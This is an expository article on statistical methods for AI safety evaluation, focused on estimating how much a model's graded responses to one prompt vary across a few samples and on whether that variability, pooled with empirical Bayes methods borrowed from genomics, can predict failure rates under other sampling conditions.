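# Using a prompt's output variability as a predictor in AI evaluations when each prompt is sampled only a few times

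## What repeated samples of one prompt measure

A large language model produces text through a long series of random choices, so the same prompt can get a different answer each time. People who test these models for safety mostly record one answer per prompt, or average a few. Psychologists who measure the same people day after day sometimes also estimate how much each person fluctuates, and use that amount to predict something else about the person. An evaluator could in principle do the same with a language model, using only a handful of answers to estimate how much its answers to one prompt vary, then using that estimate to predict how the model behaves under conditions the evaluator has not tried.

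Suppose an evaluator sends two harmful requests to a model five times each, and a grader scores every reply from 0 (harmless) to 10 (as harmful as possible). The replies to the first request score 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the replies to the second score 0, 0, 1, 4, 10. Both requests average 3, so a table of averages would show no difference between them.

An evaluator still has good reason to care about the difference. The steady request got a mildly harmful reply every time, perhaps some general background with a warning. The erratic request got two harmless replies and one at the top of the scale. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's tool for generating behavioural tests, counts a score of 7 or more as a serious failure. By that threshold, the erratic request failed once in five samples and the steady one never failed. Users can resend a request, so if the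 erratic request's true failure rate were one in five, someone who tried it five times would have a 67% chance of at least one serious failure.

### The terms

A *sample* is one response generated by a model to one prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The *temperature* controls how random each pick is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens and their raw scores differed by 1, the higher-scoring token would have a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software would always pick it. If one token begins a refusal and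 the other begins a helpful answer, the temperature can greatly change how often the model refuses. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, and so determines which random picks the software makes.

The *sampling setting* is all the conditions under which the model generates its responses: the temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the software and the model version. In *The Instability of Safety*, for example, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Each model therefore gave 20 responses per request, but only five at any one temperature. *Within-prompt variance* here means the variation among those five. Pooling all 20 would mix it with the effect of changing the temperature.

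Hosted models still give varying answers at temperature zero, which should remove all randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. This makes a setting hard to fix, because it includes other people's traffic, which the user can't see. Larsen ran the models on dedicated software and still saw some variation. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies for 73.4% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

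The *judge* is the model or person that assigns a score or label to each response. For one prompt with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the *mean* $\bar{x}$ is the ordinary average, and the *variance* is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \bar{x})^2 .$$

For the steady request, the variance is 0. The erratic request's scores are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 7 points from their mean. The squares of those distances add up to 72, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 18. The square root of the variance, about 4.2 points, is the *raw standard deviation*.

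Some of that variation may come from the judge rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues had several judge models score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Anthropic's Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied widely, particularly on tests of self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. Larsen found a smaller effect. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge assigned mixed labels on 9 of them. Within-prompt variance therefore always depends on both the model and the judge, and to isolate the model's share, an evaluator has to score some responses more than once.

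The scale also limits the variance by an amount that depends on the mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, a prompt with true mean $m$ can have a variance of at most $m(10-m)$, which is 25 for a prompt that averages 5 but less than 5 for one that averages 0.5. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran each test scenario five times. Scores varied little in scenarios with very low or very high averages, and a lot in those with averages in the middle. Anyone who finds that variable prompts fail more often elsewhere therefore needs to check whether the mean would have predicted the failures just as well. This is why the opening example holds the mean fixed at 3.

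*Data analysis for behavioral medicine* (Garnier-Villarreal, Schoemann and Yang, 2026) uses the statistical terms "location" for the mean score and "scale" for the variability of scores. A *location-scale model* estimates a separate mean and variability for each unit (here, each prompt), using all the prompts together.

Estimating them together permits *partial pooling*, or shrinkage. The statistical model pulls each prompt's noisy estimate toward the group's typical value, and pulls harder when the prompt has less data. The steady request's five samples have a standard deviation of zero, but five samples are weak evidence that the model would always give it a 3. If most other prompts in the test had standard deviations near 2, partial pooling would raise the steady request's estimate somewhat above zero and lower the erratic one's from 4.2. With fifty samples each, both estimates would move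 much less. *Modeling intraindividual means and variances from ecological momentary assessment data* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same adjustment for people who answer questionnaires on their phones several times a day. The paper points out that the ordinary formulas treat a person with few answers as if they were measured as precisely as a person with many.

Evaluators of language models already use partial pooling, though for other quantities. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which covers how to decide when an evaluation has enough data, pools nine estimates of one experimental effect, and the noisiest estimates move furthest toward the group value. Six of the nine supported the conclusion of no meaningful effect when analysed separately, and all nine did after pooling. Sharing information across the cases produced this large gain, but the gain is only as reliable as the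 assumption that the cases resemble one another.

### Noise, outcome or predictor

Most work on evaluation statistics treats variability as noise to average away. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on question $i$ into a mean $x_i$ and a random part with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The uncertainty of a model's average score over $n$ questions is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

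If the model answers every question $K$ times, the term $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ shrinks to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$, while $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, the spread in difficulty between questions, does not change. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

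*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, when both models answer the same questions, resampling the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable gap between two models is about 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

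The formula contains only the average of $\sigma_i^2$ over all the prompts, and hundreds of prompts can give a precise estimate of that average even if each has only two or three samples. Using the variance as a predictor requires each prompt's own $\sigma_i^2$, which is much harder to estimate.

Variability can also be the outcome a researcher wants to explain. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into squared bias and variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to settle on one wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. The paper then examines how variance's share of the error changes with the model's intelligence and the task's complexity. In a synthetic test environment, variance came to dominate the error as the models grew.

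Variability can also be used as a predictor. *Variability as a Predictor* (Wiley, Bei and colleagues, 2014) analysed 140 adolescents who wore motion-sensing watches for up to 14 nights of a school vacation. It estimated each adolescent's average time in bed and how much that time varied from night to night, then used both to predict self-reported sleep quality. Adolescents whose time in bed varied more reported worse sleep, even among those with the same average. The paper's Bayesian model, built for as few as five measurements per person, estimates the variability and its link to the outcome together. *MixWILD* (Dzubur, Ponnada and colleagues, 2020) provides software for related analyses.

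A prompt's variability could be tested as a predictor of its failure rate at another temperature. An evaluator might take five samples per prompt at temperature 0.5, estimate each prompt's variability, and check whether the variable prompts produce more serious failures in a hundred new samples at temperature 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a calibration run in which the overall failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. A forecast for each prompt would be useful there because the overall rate doesn't identify which prompts account for the rise. Variability could also be tested as a predictor of the failure rate when somebody paraphrases the request, or in later use, when thousands of people send similar requests.

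The outcome that variance is used to predict has to be different from the one already sampled. If the evaluator only wants the failure rate at the sampled setting, counting the failures is simpler and better than using variance.

Variance under one condition is usually expected to predict failures under another because some prompts are thought to lie near a boundary between refusal and compliance. For those prompts, a small change such as a different random sample, a reworded sentence or a higher temperature can alter the result. Gupta and colleagues describe their mid-range scenarios in much these terms. When they plotted variability against average score, they found the same hump whether they varied the scenarios slightly or repeated them unchanged. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish it, because the two plots come from separate sets of scenarios, and neither tests whether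 a scenario that varies under repetition also varies under rewording.

### From people to prompts

The psychological model carries over to AI evaluation piece by piece.

| Study of sleep | Evaluation of a language model |
|---|---|
| One adolescent | One model paired with one prompt |
| One night | One sample |
| Hours in bed that night | The judge's score for that response |
| The two-week vacation | One sampling setting |
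| Reported sleep quality | Failure rate under other conditions |

The unit of analysis has to be a pair of one prompt and one model, because a prompt that is steady on one model may be erratic on another. If an evaluation covers several models, pairs that share a prompt will tend to resemble each other, and the analysis should account for that.

The model suits language models better than people in one respect, because repeated samples of one prompt are drawn independently, while a person's nights come in an order. Somebody who sleeps badly on Monday may go to bed early on Tuesday, and bedtimes may drift later over a vacation. This drift inflates the raw standard deviation, and Wiley and colleagues let the analyst remove it by including time in the model. Dependence of each day on the one before is harder to handle. They cite an earlier method that modelled it and worked with 56 measurements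 per person, but failed to produce estimates with 7 or 14. Their own model leaves out day-to-day dependence, which is a simplification for people.

For prompts it is close to the truth. Each sample starts from the same text with no trace of the samples before it, provided that the evaluator opens a fresh conversation each time. Wang notes that people cannot forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it again, whereas a language model can supply independent repeats. Broadwater likewise treats each response as an independent event, with no memory and no deterioration over time. (Server load and silent updates to a hosted model are exceptions, and a reason to collect all the samples close together.)

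An evaluator can take more samples more easily than a psychologist can add nights to a study. Evaluators still often take only a few because a test may have thousands of prompts, each run may be a long task with many steps, and human judges are slow. Broadwater took 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero but only 20 at temperature 0.8, partly to limit the work of labelling.

The sleep model fits AI evaluations less well when the setting changes. It assumes that each adolescent's variability is stable over the two weeks, and Wiley and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that met this assumption. An evaluator can change the temperature, the system prompt or the model version between samples, and usually wants to draw conclusions about settings other than the one sampled. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions that a language model answers with a single token.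 A question that it gets right 60% of the time at temperature 1 has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. At temperature zero the model gets it right every time and the variance is zero. A question at 40% also has a variance of 0.24, but at temperature zero the model gets it wrong every time. An evaluator could predict the results at temperature zero from the means at temperature 1, but not from the variances.

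As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit the full model to AI safety data, so the case for the model rests on evidence about its parts. Whether within-prompt variance could work as a predictor depends on whether a few samples can measure it well enough to tell prompts apart, and whether what they measure still holds when the sampling setting changes.

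## How much a few samples reveal about a prompt's variance

Five samples measure a prompt's mean score tolerably well and its variance badly. Suppose the judge's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with true variance $\sigma^2$. An evaluator who takes $n$ samples and computes the sample variance $s^2$ will get the right answer on average, but any single $s^2$ can land far from $\sigma^2$. The quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a *chi-squared distribution* with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $n-1$ squared draws from a standard bell curve. (The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread. Estimating the mean uses up one of the $n$.) That distribution has a variance of $2(n-1)$, so

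$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2 \mid \sigma^2) = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}\right)^2 \times 2(n-1) = \frac{2\sigma^4}{n-1}.$$

If a prompt's scores are normally distributed, the sample variance $s^2$ from five samples has a variance of $\sigma^4/2$. Its standard error is therefore about 71% of $\sigma^2$, the variance the evaluator is trying to measure.

HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university workbook, gives the usual way to turn a sample standard deviation into a range for the true one, which is to build an interval for the variance from the chi-squared distribution and take square roots. With five samples, and so four degrees of freedom, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.484 to 11.14. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation therefore runs from $\sqrt{4/11.14} = 0.60$ to $\sqrt{4/0.484} = 2.87$ times the observed one, and it narrows slowly with more samples.

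| Samples | Standard error of $s^2$, as a share of $\sigma^2$ | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.88 to 1.16 |

A few samples can still show which of two prompts is more variable when the difference is large. If one prompt's true standard deviation is four times the other's, five samples of each rank them in the wrong order only about 1% of the time. The error rate rises to 10% when the true standard deviation is twice as large, and to 23% when it is one and a half times as large. Taking twenty samples of each would reduce the 23% to about 4%.

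All these numbers assume normal scores, and a judge's scores are not normal. The erratic request from the opening example had a raw standard deviation of 4.2, which gives an interval from 2.5 to 12.2, although no set of scores between 0 and 10 can have a true standard deviation above 5. For the steady request, the formula gives an interval of zero width at zero, which is far too certain. For other distributions the sampling variance becomes

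$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2 \mid \sigma^2) = \sigma^4\left(\frac{2}{n-1} + \frac{\kappa}{n}\right),$$

where $\kappa$, the excess kurtosis, is zero for a normal distribution and positive when rare extreme scores contribute much of the variance. At $\kappa = 3$, the value for a sharply peaked distribution with long tails, five samples give a sampling variance of $1.1\sigma^4$, more than double the normal figure. A prompt that nearly always gets a harmless reply and occasionally gets a terrible one has a large positive $\kappa$. So the normal formulas are too optimistic for some of the prompts that a safety evaluator most wants to find. (Refuse-or-comply labels depart so far from the bell curve that they need a different model.)

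### Reliability across a set of prompts

A noisy measurement can still be useful if the things being measured differ a lot. For example, a scale that is off by two kilograms can tell elephants from mice. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in the estimates across prompts that comes from real differences between the prompts rather than from noise.

To derive it, write each prompt's sample variance as $s^2 = \sigma^2 + e$, where $e$ is the sampling error. Since $e$ averages zero whatever the value of $\sigma^2$, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. The sampling variance differs from prompt to prompt because it depends on $\sigma^4$, so the formula takes its average over the prompts:

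$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2) + \dfrac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4]}{n-1}}.$$

Suppose the prompts' true variances have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2) = 0.25$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4] = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. With five samples per prompt, the reliability is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.625)$, or about 0.29, so more than two thirds of the variation in estimated variance between prompts is noise. With 20 samples, the reliability is 0.66. These figures depend heavily on how much the prompts' true variances differ.

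| Standard deviation of the true variances, relative to their mean | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | Samples needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 137 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 41 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 17 |

However much the prompts' true variances differ, the reliability of $s^2$ can never exceed $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is two thirds for five samples. This is because prompts with larger true variances also have larger sampling errors in $s^2$. The ceiling doesn't apply to $\log s^2$, whose sampling error has the same size for every prompt. With five samples, though, $\log s^2$ only reaches a reliability of 0.8 if the true variances typically differ from one another by a factor of five or more.

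Psychologists reached similar figures for people. In 2012, Wang and Grimm calculated the reliability of each person's standard deviation and variance. Wiley and colleagues report that, by this calculation, a researcher could need as many as 50 repeated observations per person to reach a reliability of 0.8, even with a questionnaire whose own reliability was 0.9. The formula above gives 41 for its middle case, but it doesn't account for errors in the questionnaire.

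The judge that scores a language model's responses corresponds to the questionnaire, and its inconsistency lowers reliability more than one might expect. In the middle case, adding judge noise with a variance of 0.5 to every prompt raises the average variance from 1 to 1.5 but leaves the real differences between prompts the same size. Reliability with five samples falls from 0.29 to 0.17, and the number of samples needed for a reliability of 0.8 rises from 41 to 81. Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores would recover most of the lost reliability without any new samples from the model.

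A prompt's mean is much easier to measure than its variance. If prompts' true means differ about as much as repeated samples of one prompt do, the mean of five samples has a reliability of $5/6$, or 0.83. *Reliabilities of Intraindividual Variability Indicators with Autocorrelated Longitudinal Data* compared means with measures of variability in simulations of people whose answers on each occasion depend on their answers on the previous one. The individual mean was generally the most reliable measure, and every measure of variability became more reliable with more assessments and a better scale.

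A measure can be useful even when its reliability is low. In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Emotional Variability Across Time*, Mader, Rohrer and colleagues (2025) fitted Bayesian location-scale models to people's daily reports of their emotions and got reliabilities of about 0.64 for variability. They judge that this can be enough for predictions about groups. The corresponding use with prompts would be to show that variable prompts fail more often in general. Flagging a particular prompt as dangerous because its five scores varied would require much higher reliability.

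It is unclear where a real test set would fall in the table, but the bottom row is plausible. If half the prompts had zero variance and the other half all had the same positive variance, the standard deviation of the variances would equal their mean. Test sets with many requests that a model always refuses may resemble this. Much of the measurable difference in variance would then be between prompts whose scores vary and prompts whose scores never do, and the mean score already separates many of those.

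### Borrowing information from the other prompts

Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression in Microarray Experiments*, gives a formula for partial pooling that is simple enough to work by hand. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how the true variances differ across the whole set before anyone looks at a particular prompt:

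$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sim \frac{\chi^2_{d_0}}{d_0 s_0^2}.$$

Here $s_0^2$ is the typical variance, and $d_0$ describes how closely the prompts' variances cluster around it. When $d_0$ is large, the variances are nearly equal. The prior has the same effect as earlier data on the prompt with $d_0$ degrees of freedom and a sample variance of $s_0^2$.

The derivation is easiest in terms of $\tau = 1/\sigma^2$. The prior density of $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^{d_0/2-1}e^{-d_0 s_0^2\tau/2}$, and the probability of observing $s^2$ is proportional to $\tau^{(n-1)/2}e^{-(n-1)s^2\tau/2}$. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

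$$p(\tau \mid s^2) \propto \tau^{(d_0+n-1)/2-1}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[d_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s^2\right]\right).$$

This has the same form as the prior, with the degrees of freedom and the sums of squares added together. Its mean is $(d_0+n-1)/(d_0 s_0^2+(n-1)s^2)$, and turning that upside down gives the pooled variance:

$$\tilde{s}^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s^2}{d_0 + n - 1}.$$

The estimate of a prompt's variance is a weighted average of the typical variance, $s_0^2$, and the prompt's observed variance, with weights $d_0$ and $n-1$. Suppose $d_0 = 6$, $s_0^2 = 1$ and $n = 5$. A prompt with an observed variance of 4 gets an estimate of $(6 + 16)/10 = 2.2$. A prompt whose five scores were identical gets $(6 + 0)/10 = 0.6$, which is more sensible than zero. With 50 samples per prompt and the same observed variances, the estimates would be 3.7 and 0.11, because the observed variance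 would have 49 degrees of freedom and the prior would still have six.

The evaluator does not have to guess $d_0$ and $s_0^2$, because the collection of sample variances contains the information. Smyth works with their logarithms. Across prompts, the variance of $\log s^2$ is the sum of a part due to sampling, which depends only on $n$, and a part due to real differences, which depends only on $d_0$:

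$$\mathrm{Var}(\log s^2) = \psi'\!\left(\frac{n-1}{2}\right) + \psi'\!\left(\frac{d_0}{2}\right).$$

Any statistics package can compute $\psi'$, the trigamma function. With five samples per prompt, sampling contributes 0.645 to the variance of the logarithms of the observed variances. If that variance is 1.04, real differences between prompts account for the remaining 0.395, which corresponds to $d_0 = 6$. The average of the logarithms then gives $s_0^2$. If the observed spread is no larger than sampling alone would produce, Smyth sets $d_0$ to infinity and every prompt receives the same variance. An evaluator who got that result would have no evidence that the prompts differ in variability, and so could not use the estimates as a predictor.

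This works only with many prompts. In the example, the estimate of $d_0$ would typically fall between 5.4 and 6.8 with 1,000 prompts (one standard error either way), but between about 4 and 14 with 50.

### The precedent in genetics

Smyth devised the method for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Laboratories could often afford only a few chips, so each gene had only a few measurements. To find genes whose activity differed between two groups, such as mutant and normal fish, biologists divided each gene's average difference by its standard error, which gives a *t-statistic*. Among thousands of genes, a few will have tiny sample variances by chance, and so will have large t-statistics even when their average differences are small.

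One of Smyth's data sets compared normal zebrafish with fish that carried a mutation in the BMP2 gene. It had four chips and 8,448 measured spots, with three degrees of freedom per spot. The estimate of $d_0$ was 4.17, so the typical variance got 58% of the weight. Before pooling, one obscure spot had a t-statistic of 39, compared with 24 and 20 for the two spots that measured BMP2. Pooling cut the obscure spot's value to 12, while the BMP2 spots had values of 21 and 20 and ranked first and second. Two spots for Dlx3, a known target of BMP2, ranked third and fourth.

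Smyth also ran simulations with 15,000 genes, 300 of which truly differed, and four degrees of freedom per gene, the same as five samples of a prompt. The method recovered the group values almost exactly. When the correct weight on the prior was 0.5, the estimates averaged 0.500 over 100 simulated data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Pooling improved the ranking of genes only slightly. With that same weight, the chance that a gene with a real difference ranked above one without rose from 0.748 to 0.759. The largest gain, from 0.750 to 0.771, came when all the genes had nearly the same true variance.

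More than twenty years later, the approach is standard. *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance* (2026) describes limma, the software that implements it, as perhaps the most widely used method in genomics for this kind of problem. *How does limma-trend work?* (Nandy, Ling and Ignatiadis, 2026) lists methods derived from it for proteins, fats and cell counts. A typical data set in this field has thousands of units, sometimes with single-digit degrees of freedom each, much like a safety test with thousands of prompts and five samples per prompt.

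The precedent from genetics is good evidence that group values can be learned from thousands of small samples, and that pooled variances are closer to the right size. It is weaker evidence for using variability to predict failures. Geneticists want to know about a gene's mean, and they need the variance only to judge that mean. A pooled variance helps them even if all the genes have the same true variance (in Smyth's simulations, it helped most in that case). An evaluator needs the prompts' true variances to differ, and needs to know which prompts have the large ones.

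Units with extreme variances can also distort the group values. *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes and improves power to detect differential expression* (2016) addresses data in which a few genes vary far more than the rest. These genes inflate the spread of the log variances, which lowers the estimate of $d_0$ and so reduces pooling for every other gene. The remedy is to pull the most extreme sample variances in to a chosen percentile before estimating the prior. With prompts, the trouble would probably come from very low variances. A judge who gives whole-number scores will produce many sample variances of exactly zero, which have no logarithm. The same adjustment can handle a few zeros, but if a third of the prompts score the same every time, the evaluator needs a model that allows for zero variances.

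### What pooling leaves unchanged

If every prompt has five samples and the same prior, pooling doesn't change how the prompts rank by variance. In the worked example, the pooled variance is $0.6 + 0.4s^2$, which rises with the raw variance $s^2$. An evaluator who picks the hundred most variable prompts for closer study will therefore pick the same hundred with or without pooling.

Pooling also doesn't change the correlation between variance and any other quantity, because it only multiplies every variance by the same positive number and adds a constant. If raw variances have a correlation of 0.16 with failure rates at another temperature, pooled variances do too.

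A more flexible prior does not improve the ranking of prompts. *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound $\chi^2$ decisions* (2023) drops Smyth's assumption about the prior's shape and estimates the shape from the data. The pooled values are then no longer a linear function of the raw ones, so correlations can change somewhat. But with equal sample counts and normal scores, a larger $s^2$ is evidence for a larger $\sigma^2$ under any common prior, so the prompts stay in the same order.

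Pooling can change how prompts rank by variance when they have different numbers of samples. With the same prior as before, a prompt with three samples and a variance of 4 gets a pooled value of 1.75. A prompt with 20 samples and a variance of 3 gets 2.52, so it now ranks higher because its estimate is based on more samples. This would matter in an evaluation where some runs crash or time out, or where the evaluator samples the doubtful prompts more often.

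Using information about the prompts can also change how they rank by estimated variance. Limma-trend, the version of the method that Nandy and colleagues analyse, replaces the single typical variance with a curve that depends on some feature of each unit. The feature can be the number of fragments the instrument detected for a protein, or it might be the topic, length or ambiguity of a prompt. Suppose the typical variance is 0.5 for blatantly criminal requests and 2 for ambiguous ones, with $d_0 = 6$ and five samples per prompt. A criminal request with an observed variance of 2.5 then has an estimated variance of 1.3, while an ambiguous one with an observed variance of 1.5 has an estimated variance of 1.8. If the feature does predict variability, the new ranking will be better than the old one.

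The prompt's mean score is the most tempting feature to use, since scores near the middle of the scale have more room to vary. Geneticists do the equivalent by default, but Nandy and colleagues show that it needs care because the mean and the variance come from the same measurements. They derive a condition on the experiment's design under which the procedure remains valid. In their simulations, MAnorm2, a popular package that breaks this condition, produced too many false discoveries. Prompts also present a further difficulty, because with five samples, a variance pooled toward a curve that predicts it from the mean carries largely the same information as the mean. If that variance predicts failures, the evaluator will have trouble telling whether variability contributed anything.

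An evaluator can also separate prompts that look identical by getting more information from each sample. Two prompts might both get five refusals and five scores of zero. If the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities, they might show that one prompt had a 1% chance of a helpful opening and the other a 20% chance. The second prompt would still produce five refusals in a row about a third of the time. A judge who can tell a hesitant refusal from a flat one would provide the same kind of information.

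### What noise does to a later prediction

Suppose a prompt's failure rate under new conditions, $Y$, depends on its true variance by $Y = \alpha + \beta\sigma^2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the failure rate. The evaluator only has $s^2 = \sigma^2 + e$ and fits a regression line to that. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. If the evaluator measures the outcome on fresh samples, the error $e$ has nothing to do with $Y$, so

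$$\text{fitted slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, s^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2) + \dfrac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4]}{n-1}} = \beta \times \text{reliability}.$$

Unreliable variance estimates shrink the measured effect, a problem called *attenuation*. If each extra unit of variance adds 10 percentage points to the true failure rate, an evaluator with five samples per prompt and a reliability of 0.29 will measure an increase of only 2.9 points on average. The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.16.

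Pooling can correct the bias in the slope. Under Smyth's prior, the average of $\sigma^2$ given the data is $(d_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s^2)/(d_0 + n - 3)$, which differs from the pooled variance only in its denominator. The weight on $s^2$ is $(n-1)/(d_0+n-3)$, which exactly equals the reliability if $d_0$ is above 4, so that the true variances have a finite spread. Using this average as the predictor multiplies the differences between prompts by the reliability, which divides the slope by the same factor, so the regression recovers $\beta$. In the example with $d_0 = 6$ and five samples, the raw variances give half the true slope, and this average gives the full slope. Smyth's own formula shrinks the differences slightly too much and gives 1.25 times the true slope. The extra shrinkage makes no difference to a geneticist's t-statistics, but it would matter here.

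The standard error of the slope grows by the same factor as the slope, however, so the evidence that the slope differs from zero is no stronger than before. Pooling corrects the estimated size of an effect and adds no power to detect it. (Wiley and colleagues' joint model also carries the uncertainty about each variance through to the slope.)

Attenuation gets worse once the mean enters the regression, as it must if the evaluator wants to know what variance adds. The mean accounts for some of the real differences in variance and for little of the noise, so what remains is noisier. If the mean is free of error and explains a share $R^2$ of the differences in $s^2$, the reliability $\lambda$ falls to

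$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda - R^2}{1 - R^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.29$ and $R^2 = 0.10$, only 0.21 of the coefficient is left. Political scientists have the same problem when they compare each country only with itself over time, which discards the lasting differences between countries but keeps the measurement error. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) calculates the loss for 20 common variables in that field and finds that the typical one keeps roughly 50% to 80% of its coefficient. Variables that barely change within a country lose much more.

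More prompts can make up for noisy variance estimates if the aim is to detect a general link. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator who knew the true variances would need about 85 prompts. With five samples per prompt and a reliability of 0.29, the evaluator would need about 300 prompts, or 1,500 samples. With 20 samples per prompt, about 130 prompts would be enough, but they would require 2,600 samples. Four or five samples per prompt is close to the design with the fewest total samples, as long as measuring the outcome requires no additional ones. If each prompt also needs 100 fresh samples to establish its failure rate under the new conditions, the totals rise to about 32,000 samples for the five-sample design and 16,000 for the twenty-sample one, and the total is lowest with around 33 samples per prompt for estimating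 variance.

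## Simulation tests of a model that uses variability as a predictor

To test a statistical method by simulation, a researcher chooses the true effect of variability on some outcome, generates artificial data with that effect, and checks whether the method recovers it. Wiley and colleagues tested their sleep model this way with as few as five measurements per person, matching the five samples per prompt in the running example.

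Earlier models mostly treated variability as an outcome. In 2008, Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas published a location-scale model that estimates how much each person fluctuates and which characteristics go with larger fluctuations. In 2012, Wang, Hamaker and Bergeman extended this approach to account for how each day depends on the day before. Their model is the one that failed with 7 or 14 measurements per person, even in a sample of more than 200 people. By then, medical statisticians had begun to use variability as a predictor. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Modeling Variance of Intensive Longitudinal Biomarker Data*, write that Gao and colleagues linked fluctuating eye pressure to glaucoma in 2011, and that Elliott and colleagues linked variable cognitive scores to later dementia in 2012. Wiley and colleagues designed their model for small psychological studies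 and released it as a free software package, VARIAN.

### The model line by line

With prompts in place of adolescents, the first line of the model describes the judge's score $x_{ij}$ for sample $j$ of prompt $i$:

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

Each prompt has its own true mean $\mu_i$ and its own true standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and its scores follow a bell curve around the mean. The next line describes how prompts differ from one another:

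$$\mu_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(m, \tau), \qquad \sigma_i \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(a, b).$$

The *gamma distribution* covers only positive numbers, which suits a standard deviation. Its mean is $a/b$ and its own standard deviation is $\sqrt{a}/b$, so a small value of $a$ means that prompts differ widely in variability. This line does the partial pooling, as Smyth's prior did for variances. The last line is a regression:

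$$Y_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\beta_0 + \alpha_1\sigma_i + \alpha_2\mu_i,\ \omega).$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome, such as the prompt's failure rate at another temperature, and $\omega$ covers everything else that affects it. The evaluator wants to know $\alpha_1$, the change in the outcome for each extra point of true standard deviation among prompts with the same true mean. The regression can also include other features of the prompt, such as its length or topic.

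### Estimating both parts together

A two-step analysis first estimates every $\sigma_i$ from the scores, then runs the regression as if those estimates were exact. Wiley and colleagues instead estimate all the unknowns in one step, from a single posterior distribution:

$$p(\text{unknowns} \mid x, Y) \propto p(\text{group values}) \prod_i p(Y_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i)\, p(\mu_i)\, p(\sigma_i) \prod_j p(x_{ij} \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

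No simple formula gives the answer, so the software uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that draws thousands of sets of plausible values. One set might give the steady request a standard deviation of 0.4 and the erratic one 3.1, and another might give them 0.9 and 4.6. Each set also contains a slope $\alpha_1$ that is plausible for those values. The spread of the slopes across the sets therefore includes the uncertainty about each prompt's variability.

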